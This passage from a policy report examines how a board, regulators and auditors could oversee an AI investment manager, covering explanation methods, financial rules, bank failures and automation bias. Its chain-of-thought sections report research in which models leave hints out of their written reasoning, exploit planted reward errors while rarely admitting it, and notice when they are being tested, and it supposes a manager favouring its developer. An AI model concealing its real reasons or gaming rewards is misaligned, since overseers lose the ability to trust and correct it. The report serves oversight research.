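| Order growth only | 7 percent |
| Debt only | 5 percent |
| Both | 10 percent |

If order growth is revealed first, it adds 3 points and debt then adds 3. If debt is revealed first, it adds 1 point and order growth then adds 5. The average over the two orders is 4 points for order growth and 2 for debt, for a total of 6. In general, an input *i* gets the average of *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) over all possible orders, where *S* is the set of inputs revealed before *i* and *v*(*S*) is the prediction based on them. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the average.

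These figures explain one prediction by comparing the company with an average one. They are a poor guide to how the prediction would change if the company's circumstances changed. If its order growth fell back to average, the prediction would drop to about 5 percent, a fall of 5 points rather than 4.

Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. Suppose a program uses only order growth, although it also receives figures for sales growth, and the two always move together. To hide an input, the method has to replace it with another value. It can borrow one from a random company. Order growth then gets all 6 points and sales growth gets none, which describes the program correctly. But the method has to invent companies with soaring orders and shrinking sales, for which a more complicated program might give meaningless predictions. The method can instead fill in a value that fits the inputs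 it hasn't hidden. Since either figure can then be inferred from the other, each gets 3 points, and half the credit goes to a number the program ignores.

A developer can also exploit the invented companies to hide how a program makes decisions. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program to discriminate by race on real cases but not on artificial ones, so the usual attribution methods, which rely on artificial cases, made it look harmless.

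An AI manager built on a language model would read contracts and news rather than 20 numbers. Attribution could highlight the words that influenced its decision, but it wouldn't give a director any reasoning to dispute.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read and dispute this text. But nothing in the way a model works guarantees that the text describes how the model reached its answer.

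*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The written steps must determine the answer (sufficiency) and include everything in the prompt that affected it (completeness). The model must also rely on the steps to reach its answer, rather than answering directly from the prompt and writing a rationale to match (necessity).

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours another answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Later papers often quote a lower rate, such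 as the "less than 20%" in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), because the rate was below 20 percent for many individual kinds of hint. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a planted error. The models learned to exploit the error almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in under 2 percent of cases.

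Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's test of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A fund could therefore make faithfulness a criterion when choosing a model.

The same experiment shows that it matters which text overseers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 cases in which the 12 models gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. In 55.4 percent of them, the visible answer left out signs of the hint that appeared in the model's private reasoning. The rate ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. Some models may have picked the same wrong answer without the hint, so these cases may not all show its influence.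 A low rate isn't always a good sign, because a model that never mentions the hint anywhere would score zero. Still, a board that receives only the AI manager's final memo could miss information that appears in its full reasoning.

Some researchers think hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In its experiments, small models read that "a Stanford professor" favoured a certain answer. Such a remark might change the steps a model writes, and those steps might then really produce the answer, so the text would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning "unfaithful", but it wouldn't reassure an overseer much. If an AI manager financed a data centre because a note in the file mentioned that the AI's developer wanted it, a memo about electricity prices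 would be misleading even if every sentence in it were true. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that assessed faithfulness and ease of monitoring separately, and found that models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

Explanations may also be least reliable when a decision is close. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that final answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was more uncertain, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. It found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, so a good investment record is little evidence that the AI manager's stated reasons are the real ones.

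### Changing the facts and running the decision again

Overseers can test a model's stated reason without knowing how the model works internally. *Position* (2026) describes a method for doing this, which is to change the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies.

Suppose an AI manager refuses to finance a battery factory and explains in a memo that the only customer can cancel its order. The overseers can test this explanation by making a copy of the file in which the customer can't cancel. Since the model's answers can vary, they run each version 20 times. If the refusals fall from 18 to 4, the customer's right to cancel mattered. If they fall only from 18 to 17, either the stated reason was not the real one or the AI manager had another reason that was sufficient by itself. The overseers can then change details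 that weren't in the memo, such as the founder's name or the order of the documents.

This test directly predicts behaviour in the cases that overseers try, and gives good evidence about which facts caused a decision. It can't cover every case, though, and like Shapley values, it can involve inputs that are inconsistent. A firm order, for example, might conflict with a letter elsewhere in the file in which a bank worries about cancellation, and the model may react to the inconsistency. *Position* suggests that developers could also train models on this kind of test, so that the models' reasons predict their behaviour better.

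Another approach is to insert a mistake into one of the model's written reasoning steps and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* concludes that the role of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that errors stop having any effect about 70 to 85 percent of the way through the text. The model may simply have finished working out its answer by then, but the finding suggests that overseers should read the beginning of a long chain of thought more carefully than the end.

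### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find the cause of a model's answer in its internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the researchers look for patterns in these lists that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a city or a legal risk. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see how the answer changes.

In March 2025 Anthropic used such methods to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, which justifies the answer but isn't how the model reached it.

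Anthropic reported that its method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. An AI manager might read thousands of pages before one vote. AI systems can now do some of the analysis, but as of late 2026 no published method appears able to give a complete account of a decision based on that much text.

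Interpretability could be useful sooner for narrower questions. A board that suspected an AI manager of favouring its developer could ask researchers to find the pattern in the model that represents the developer, suppress it and see whether the manager still approves the investment. The board wouldn't need to understand the whole decision. AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, however, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening.

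### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should use models that people can read, rather than try to explain ones they can't. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that was always right could replace the model. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret. She expects this to be common, because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

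A fund might use a scorecard like this for new factories:

- Orders are growing: +2
- Debt is low: +1
- The main customer can cancel: −3
- Finance the factory if the total is 2 or more.

A factory with growing orders, low debt and a customer who can cancel scores 0, so the fund turns it down. Anyone can work out why, and what the fund would have decided if the contract had been firmer. The founder can contest the decision by showing that the customer can't cancel.

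But simple models may earn less. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, 2020) compared ways of predicting US share returns. Before trading costs, a strategy based on neural networks earned more than twice as much for the risk it took as one based on a simple regression with three inputs. A national capital fund would lose much less by using a simple model, since it could rarely profit by trading against other investors, but it would still lose something. Norges Bank's choice of individual shares and bonds has added 0.14 percentage points a year. If a simple model added only half as much, a fund with NOK 21,000 billion would lose about NOK 15 billion a year. Citizens might accept that loss in return for decisions they can check.

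Founders would also soon learn the scorecard and tailor their applications to it, perhaps by getting friendly companies to place orders. Another objection is that a scorecard can't read a merger agreement or judge whether a director is any good. A language model could read the documents and pass specific facts to the scorecard, such as whether a customer can cancel an order, and people could then check each fact against the documents. This works less well for judgments. If the language model rates a board's competence at two out of five, the scorecard is still easy to read, but the model has made the hard part of the decision in a way that people can't easily check.

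### Do people explain themselves any better?

Supporters of delegation can reply that boards have never really known why human managers act. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but when asked why, none of them mentioned its position.

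Professional investors can also be unaware of flaws in their own decisions. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, by Klakow Akepanidtaworn and colleagues, examined institutional portfolios worth an average of $573 million. Their managers were skilled at buying, but would have done better by choosing at random which shares to sell. They tended to sell the holdings whose prices had recently risen or fallen the most, which reduced their returns, and presumably few of them gave this as their reason in reports to clients.

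An AI manager is easier to question in one way. It can reassess a company 20 times in an afternoon, with one clause in the description changed and no memory of its earlier assessments, which a person can't do. On the other hand, a human manager who lies to a board risks dismissal or prosecution, and a fund with hundreds of managers will usually have some who notice a colleague's weak reasoning. If a single AI model makes every decision, the same gap between stated and real reasons could affect all of them.

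The table compares what overseers can get from each source.

| Source | Record | Forecast | Cause | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software logs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shapley values | No | Weak | Partly, for programs with few inputs | Weak |
| An AI's written reasoning | No | Weak | Unreliable | Yes |
| Rerunning a decision with changed facts | No | Yes, close to the cases tried | Partly | No |
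| Interpretability research | No | Partly | Partly, with a lot of work | No |
| A readable model | If someone keeps a log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An interview with a human manager | Partly | Weak | Unreliable | Yes |

For an AI manager built on a language model, the best practical combination is probably a log, written reasons and reruns that test those reasons.

### What financial rules require

European rules come closest to requiring explanations. Under MiFID II's rules on algorithmic trading, a firm's compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. In a briefing of 26 February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), infers from this that algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. The briefing isn't binding, and ESMA doesn't specify what would count as an explanation.

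ESMA says firms must test an algorithm again after any material change, which can include retraining its machine-learning parts, and must watch for small adjustments that add up to a large one. Firms also need "hard blocks" that stop orders above set limits on price, value or volume, and that traders can't override. These blocks work even if nobody understands the orders they stop. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds that firms should take account of the risks of generative AI when they design these controls.

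These rules still apply when a person authorises each trade, because ESMA treats a trade as algorithmic if a program sets its timing, price or quantity. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is exempt, provided the trader then places the order without an algorithm. MiFID II exempts the EU's central banks, so a national capital fund might be outside the rules altogether, depending on its legal form.

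The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which do not currently include those used for investment management. The financial uses listed as high-risk in *Annex III* are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is not high-risk either, but notes that the list is subject to review every year.

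Some of the fund's other work could still count as high-risk. Annex III includes AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, and an AI manager might evaluate candidates for executive jobs or company boards. It is unclear whether electing a director counts as recruitment. William Fry, another law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. A fund that wanted to avoid the stricter rules would therefore have reason to use a separate system for appointments.

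The EU's rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of its AI Act apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Developers will then have to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the results. People significantly affected by a decision will also be able to ask for an explanation of its main elements and the AI's role in it. The technical standards are late, and only one of those for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026.

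IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, issued guidance on AI for asset managers in 2021. The guidance calls for compliance and risk staff to be able to understand and challenge a firm's algorithms, but it is not directly binding. An IOSCO report in March 2025 discussed poor explainability as a risk but added no requirements.

The United States appears to have no general rule that investment managers must explain an algorithm's individual decisions. In 2017 SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers describe their algorithms to customers, including the assumptions and limits. Bank regulators' 2011 guidance called for people who hadn't built a model to challenge it. Lenders must give rejected credit applicants the main reasons, however complicated their model is, but founders whom an investment fund turns down have no such right.

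The trading rules cover orders to buy and sell, so none of them would apply when an AI manager votes to remove a company's directors. A legislature could require the fund to send the directors its reasons and the supporting documents at least two weeks before such a vote. The directors could then point out errors, and overseers could correct them and have the AI manager decide again before the fund voted.

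## Supervising risks that the supervisors do not understand

The board of a fund with an AI manager would have to approve risks that it couldn't fully assess. Bank boards and pension trustees have long done this, and the inquiries into their worst losses describe what those boards and trustees saw and missed.

### UBS: hedged positions drop out of the reports

The Swiss bank UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion on American mortgages and related assets in 2007 and the first half of 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) traces about half of this to one product.

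A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many bonds and divides them into slices. The junior slices take the first losses, and the "super senior" slice loses money only when the others are gone. UBS built CDOs largely from bonds backed by risky mortgages and sold them to investors, but it kept the super senior slices, which paid too little interest to sell easily. It held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began. Senior management didn't know this, for three reasons:

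1. Rating agencies gave the super senior slices their top grade, AAA. UBS's risk models treated them like other AAA bonds, although the slices beneath them could vanish quickly if many borrowers defaulted together.
2. UBS bought protection against losses and then counted the positions as hedged. Some of this protection covered only the first 2 to 4 percent.
3. Reports to senior management left out hedged positions.

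Suppose UBS held $100 million of a CDO and had protection against the first 3 percent of losses. The reports would show an exposure of zero. If the CDO lost 40 percent of its value, UBS would lose $37 million.

UBS's internal auditors warned a risk committee that AAA ratings on such products were fragile. The committee asked whether the investment bank had similar positions but did not get an answer until after the crisis had started. UBS analysts published pessimistic research on the mortgages, but even they did not expect losses on AAA securities.

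The commission found no evidence that risk staff had knowingly ignored the danger. Traders and managers believed their own optimistic reports. UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders, as described by Lanka Business Online, also blamed risk staff for not challenging the CDO desk enough and the pay system for doing too little to protect the bank's long-term interests. An honest AI manager could mislead its board in the same way, by reporting a mistaken measure of risk that it relied on itself.

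### HBOS: risks in plain sight

HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001, failed mainly because of ordinary property loans. Its board approved annual plans that aimed for a return on equity of about 20 percent and a market share of 15 to 20 percent in every main business. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by the British regulators FCA and PRA, found that the strategy never clearly set out how much risk the bank was willing to take.

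In 2007 the HBOS board expected mortgage lending to become harder and decided to rely more on the corporate division, which lent heavily on commercial property, a market then close to its peak. When funding dried up that summer, HBOS planned to slow its lending, but the corporate and international divisions kept lending well above plan for the rest of the year. By 1 October 2008 the bank needed emergency money from the Bank of England.

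Only one of HBOS's 12 non-executive directors had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007, according to MinterEllison's *Governance lessons from the new report on HBOS's demise*. A parliamentary commission called the board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose" (quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *UK*, 2013). The commission's report, quoted in Financial Planning Today, concluded that top managers were incapable of understanding some of the risks. *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the Board”* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013) estimates that bad loans and investments would have made HBOS insolvent even without its funding problems.

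A list of loans by type would have shown the directors of HBOS how much the bank depended on commercial property. Unlike the directors of UBS, they didn't need to understand complicated securities. Better explanations from an AI manager would therefore help only if the board asked what could go wrong.

### JPMorgan: a new model halves the measured risk

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies repay their debts. The bets were so large that other traders called the person behind them the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

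The bank limited the portfolio mainly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that the portfolio should exceed on only about one day in 20. In January 2012 the unit that held the portfolio exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Senior executives approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit. At the end of the month the unit switched to a new VaR model, which cut its VaR from $132 million to $66 million overnight. The traders kept buying, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

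JPMorgan's internal review later found that staff ran the new model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. Another of the bank's models had estimated in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it did lose, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

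The portfolio broke its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. JPMorgan's government supervisor received reports that mentioned the breaches and the new model but didn't follow up on them. In May the bank went back to the old model, which nearly doubled its published VaR for the first quarter.

Norway's rule of continuing to publish figures under the old method would have exposed this quickly. A new version of an AI manager might also come with a new way of estimating risk, and the board would need to see estimates from both the old and new methods before relaxing any limit.

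### British pension trustees: a hedge that needed cash

A traditional British pension scheme promises its members an income decades from now. When interest rates fall, it needs more money today to keep that promise. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds offset this by holding British government bonds (gilts), which rise in price when rates fall. Many LDI funds also borrowed, so a scheme could hedge its promises with part of its money and invest the rest in assets such as shares.

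Suppose a liability-driven investment (LDI) fund takes £100 from pension schemes, borrows £200 and buys £300 of long-term gilts. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose roughly 20 percent of their value, or £60. The fund now has £240 of gilts and still owes £200, which leaves £40 of its own money. Its debt is five times that amount, up from twice. To restore the old ratio, it must repay debt, either with £40 from the schemes or by selling £120 of gilts. If many funds sell at once, they can set off a spiral of forced selling like that of August 2007.

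This began to happen after the British government announced large tax cuts on 23 September 2022. Rates on 30-year gilts rose by half a percentage point on the following Monday alone. The Bank of England intervened that Wednesday and eventually bought £19.3 billion of gilts to stop the spiral.

The law required the trustees to take advice, but according to *Defined benefit pensions with Liability Driven Investments* (2023), a report by members of parliament on the Work and Pensions Committee, some consultants gave much the same advice to every client, and few presentations explored what would happen if rates rose a lot. Some trustees discovered only during the crisis that their LDI fund dealt once a week, or that they couldn't sell other assets in time to send it cash.

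The actuarial firm Lane, Clark & Peacock told the committee that the main cause was the speed of the rise rather than weak governance. That is partly right, since in 2018 even the Bank of England had tested for a rise of only one point. But a trustee firm said that well-run schemes had typically tested for about two points, and the Pension Protection Fund, which has its own investment team, could have raised cash within days.

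The damage is hard to measure because higher rates also made the pension promises cheaper. The regulator says that most schemes ended 2022 better funded. The outside researchers Con Keating and Iain Clacher found that almost a third of the 350 schemes they examined were worse funded. The regulators had missed the danger too. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said they had looked at 85 percent of the market, while the other 15 percent remained "relatively obscure". Much of the trouble started in that 15 percent, in funds that small schemes shared.

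### Would more experts have helped?

The wider evidence for putting more financial experts on boards is weaker than the case of HBOS suggests. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks did slightly better than others in that period, but much worse during the crisis. An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (2010), found that the effect was stronger at larger banks.

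Experts may have understood the risks and approved them because shareholders stood to gain. A bank with $100 of assets, $95 of debt and $5 of shareholders' money could make a bet that leaves it with either $110 or $90 of assets, with equal probability. The bet earns nothing on average. But shareholders end up with $15 if it wins and zero if it loses, an average of $7.50, because lenders or taxpayers bear the rest of the loss. A director who represents shareholders and can do this calculation should vote for the bet.

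Minton and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Their results don't seem to come from powerful chief executives choosing experts who wouldn't challenge them. Still, the study can't rule out that banks planning to take more risk recruited experts to help them do it.

Overconfidence is another possibility. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, found that at 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009, more expertise on the supervisory board was associated with more risk and no better performance. The paper suggests that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Cooperative banks belong to their customers and have no traded shares, so stock market pressure is a less likely explanation.

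Experts would probably be more useful on the board of a national capital fund than on a bank's board. If the fund had no debt, citizens would receive all of its gains and bear all of its losses, so directors would have less reason to approve a bad bet. However, the AI manager would learn to favor the same bets as bank shareholders if its developers rewarded it for gains and treated every loss beyond a certain size as equally bad. The board would need at least one member who could spot this in the AI's training, which takes different expertise from banking.

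### People who check algorithms

Supervisors also tend to trust a computer that is usually right, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias and distinguish two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the computer didn't flag it, and a commission error is following the computer's bad advice.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with help from a computer. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had its help noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without one. When the computer gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds followed it.

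Professionals are less easily misled by an AI's errors, but they are still misled too often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 percent and 20 percent.

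Fund staff would have days to examine a big investment, whereas a radiologist has minutes, but the staff's job is harder in other ways. The students had accurate instruments and the radiologists could look at the scan, but much of what fund staff know about a company might come from the AI manager itself. The AI would also be wrong less often than the suggestions in the mammography experiment, about a third of which were false, and it is difficult to stay alert for rare errors.

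People mostly can't oversee government algorithms in the way policies expect, according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Laws often assume that a human overseer will catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green concludes that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they use the algorithm.

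Newer experiments mostly support him. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported a test in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

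If an AI manager chose investments better than its staff, having staff review every choice might make the results worse. But these experiments measure average performance on many small tasks. A board supervises mainly to prevent rare disasters, and an intervention that cost a little in most years could still be worthwhile if it prevented one loss like JPMorgan's.

Some remedies for automation bias have been disappointing. The EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of the bias. In a later cockpit experiment by Skitka's group, training people about it reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and pairs of people did no better than individuals. Holding people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error. A fund could similarly have reviewers write down their own view of a company before they see the AI's, and grade them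 on it later.

### Losing the ability to do the work

Staff can supervise only what they still know how to do. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The clinics used the AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare how well the doctors did without it before and after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

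The doctors may have lost the habit of searching carefully. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall, and nobody knows whether the fall lasted.

Other research suggests which skills fade first. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots still handled the controls quite well, but had more trouble keeping track of where they were, planning the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

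The closest case to a fund's office is an accounting firm that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm had long used software to account for clients' equipment and buildings. When it dropped the software, it found that its accountants no longer knew how to do this work. Neither they nor their managers had noticed earlier, because the work kept getting done.

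Fund staff would probably lose the harder skills first, as the pilots did. They could go on reading accounts and placing trades while losing the judgment needed to tell whether a board of directors is any good. The loss would also be harder to detect, because a bad appointment may take years to show, whereas a laboratory can confirm within days whether a growth was an adenoma. New staff might never acquire the skill.

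### What a board can do without full understanding

In each of the four crises, the overseers relied on a figure that hid the danger, while a cruder one would have revealed it.

| Case | What overseers relied on | A cruder figure |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Exposure after hedging | Total super senior holdings |
| HBOS | Growth and return on equity | Commercial property loans as a share of all loans |
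| JPMorgan | VaR | Net size of the derivatives portfolio |
| Pension trustees | How well assets matched promises | The rise in rates that would wipe out the LDI fund |

A plain limit caps a nominal amount. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought that such limits would have counterbalanced UBS's faulty risk estimates. A national capital fund could, for example, limit the total debt of the companies it controls, without subtracting hedges or loans between them. Otherwise a fund that wasn't allowed to borrow could take the same risks by having its companies borrow.

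Limits have a cost, which is easy to calculate in the LDI case. In 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in rates of at least 2.5 percentage points, plus a margin for daily movements. If the margin is one point, the LDI fund in the example could hold only about £143 of gilts for every £100 of its own money, by the same rough arithmetic, down from £300. To keep the same hedge, a scheme would have to put in more than twice as much money and would have less left for shares. Limits are also useless if people ignore them or raise them whenever they are reached, and JPMorgan did both. Raising a limit should therefore require approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the increase, and perhaps a month's delay.

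Stress tests estimate how much the fund would lose in a specific disaster. UBS ran them, but it based its scenarios on past data and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. A board can avoid some of these problems by starting from the disaster and working backwards. The trustees could have asked how far rates would have to rise to wipe out their LDI fund. In the example the answer is about 1.7 percentage points, and a trustee with no financial training could have asked whether such a rise was impossible. This takes little time, but it requires an accurate list of what the fund owns and owes, and it doesn't estimate how likely the disaster is.

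An independent challenger's job is to argue against the manager. The challenger could be a small team of people, perhaps with an AI system from another developer. A team of 50 might cost $20 million a year, which is trivial for a fund worth trillions. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the AI manager makes 1,000 proposals a year, of which 20 are bad, and the challenger objects to 80 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones. It will raise 16 correct objections and 98 mistaken ones, so only about one in seven will be right. A busy board will soon stop listening, which may be partly why UBS and JPMorgan disregarded their own warnings. The challenger should at least be able to hold up a proposal until the manager has answered its objection in writing. The challenger may also share the manager's blind spots, as UBS's analysts did when they trusted AAA ratings.

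A board can also refuse investments it can't value. The Work and Pensions Committee suggested that the government consider restricting LDI according to whether a scheme's trustees can understand and manage the risks. A fund could apply a similar test and reject any type of investment that two independent teams value very differently. That test would have kept many institutions out of CDOs, provided that the two teams didn't both rely on the same credit ratings. But it would also rule out most young companies, because nobody really knows what they are worth, and a national capital fund might be their main source of money. The fund could allow such investments up to a small share of its assets, accepting that it might lose all of that money. Refusal works only for investments, because the fund can't stay neutral in a vote, even by abstaining.

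The fund could also keep a team of people who manage part of the portfolio without AI. If they ran 5 percent of a $2 trillion fund and earned one percentage point a year less than the AI manager, this would cost the fund $1 billion a year. In return, the fund would have people who still practised choosing directors and judging investments, and who could assess the AI's work from experience. They couldn't take over the other 95 percent at short notice, but they could train others and decide what to deal with first. The fund would have to check that they worked without AI, because staff under pressure to match the AI's returns would be tempted to ask it for advice.

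## Public audit of an AI manager

A board that has hired an AI manager may be slow to admit that it chose badly, and the fund's own challengers depend on the board for their jobs. So citizens also need a check by people whom neither the board nor the ministry can dismiss. In most countries, a supreme audit institution provides this check for the rest of government by examining how the state collects and spends money, and it usually reports to parliament.

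Public auditors do three kinds of work. Suppose a fund buys a ferry company for $500 million. A financial audit checks that the accounts record the payment and a reasonable value for the company. A compliance audit checks that the mandate allowed the purchase and that the right people approved it. A performance audit assesses whether the fund got good value and whether its way of choosing companies works. An AI manager could keep perfect accounts and obey every rule while buying bad companies, so performance audits would matter most, though they are also the hardest to do.

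### Who audits Norway's fund

The accounting firm EY audits the accounts of Norway's oil fund. Norway's parliament, the Storting, elects the 15 members of Norges Bank's Supervisory Council. The council appoints EY, approves the accounts and checks that the bank follows the law and its mandate. Riksrevisjonen, the national audit office, audits the government's accounts and gets a detailed review of the fund's audit from EY. The Storting also elects the head of Riksrevisjonen, for a four-year term, according to INTOSAI Journal.

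Parliament receives an annual report from the council, the bank's accounts with EY's opinion, the finance ministry's report on the fund, and Riksrevisjonen's findings, some of which concern value for money. When the fund was worth about NOK 3 trillion, the auditor general called it "reprehensible" that Norges Bank had paid a Malaysian firm NOK 500 million, about 15 percent of its NOK 3.3 billion mandate. *Norway’s auditor slams manager fees as ‘reprehensible’* reports the finance ministry's reply that high fees showed the managers had earned the fund far more. Both may be right, since a contract can pay too much for good results.

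Norges Bank's Supervisory Council (2026) explains in its *Report for 2025* that it gets the minutes of every executive board meeting and can examine the documents and procedures behind a decision, but doesn't supervise the bank's use of discretion. Procedure and discretion are fairly easy to separate when managers are human, but with an AI manager both would be in the same model. If auditors ran the model on a thousand old cases to see which directors it would remove, the bank could object that they were supervising its use of discretion. A law for a national capital fund should expressly allow such tests.

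The council also depends on what the bank tells it. In 2024 the council reviewed the fund's investments in Israel and concluded that the bank was following its mandate. A year later the council found that the bank apparently had more freedom to sell investments than it had mentioned during the review. The bank conceded that it could have communicated more clearly.

The council's information about AI comes from the bank as well. NBIM rates the risk from its AI as moderate, but adds that this rating is very uncertain. In a 2025–26 review of IT governance, the consultancy Advisense found the structure sound, but thought NBIM's reports lacked the detail the executive board needed to follow progress on its strategy. Neither the rating nor the review tested whether the AI tools give good answers. This lack of testing may be acceptable while people make the decisions, but it would not be if an AI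 manager made them.

### How auditors examine algorithms

The Dutch have the most concrete results. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced a framework that covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. The court then applied it to nine algorithms, ranging from a program that sends traffic fines to the right address to one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive.

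The Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine government algorithms it audited met all the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The failures were mostly mundane. Six of the organisations didn't know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office that checks passport photographs had outsourced its algorithm and couldn't verify for itself that the algorithm judged the photographs correctly. The court used a risk analysis to pick the nine (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022), so the failure rate across the whole government may be lower.

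The court also warned that stopping an algorithm has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for care budgets, staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse. Auditors of a national capital fund should therefore check whether the fund's staff could cope if the AI manager stopped.

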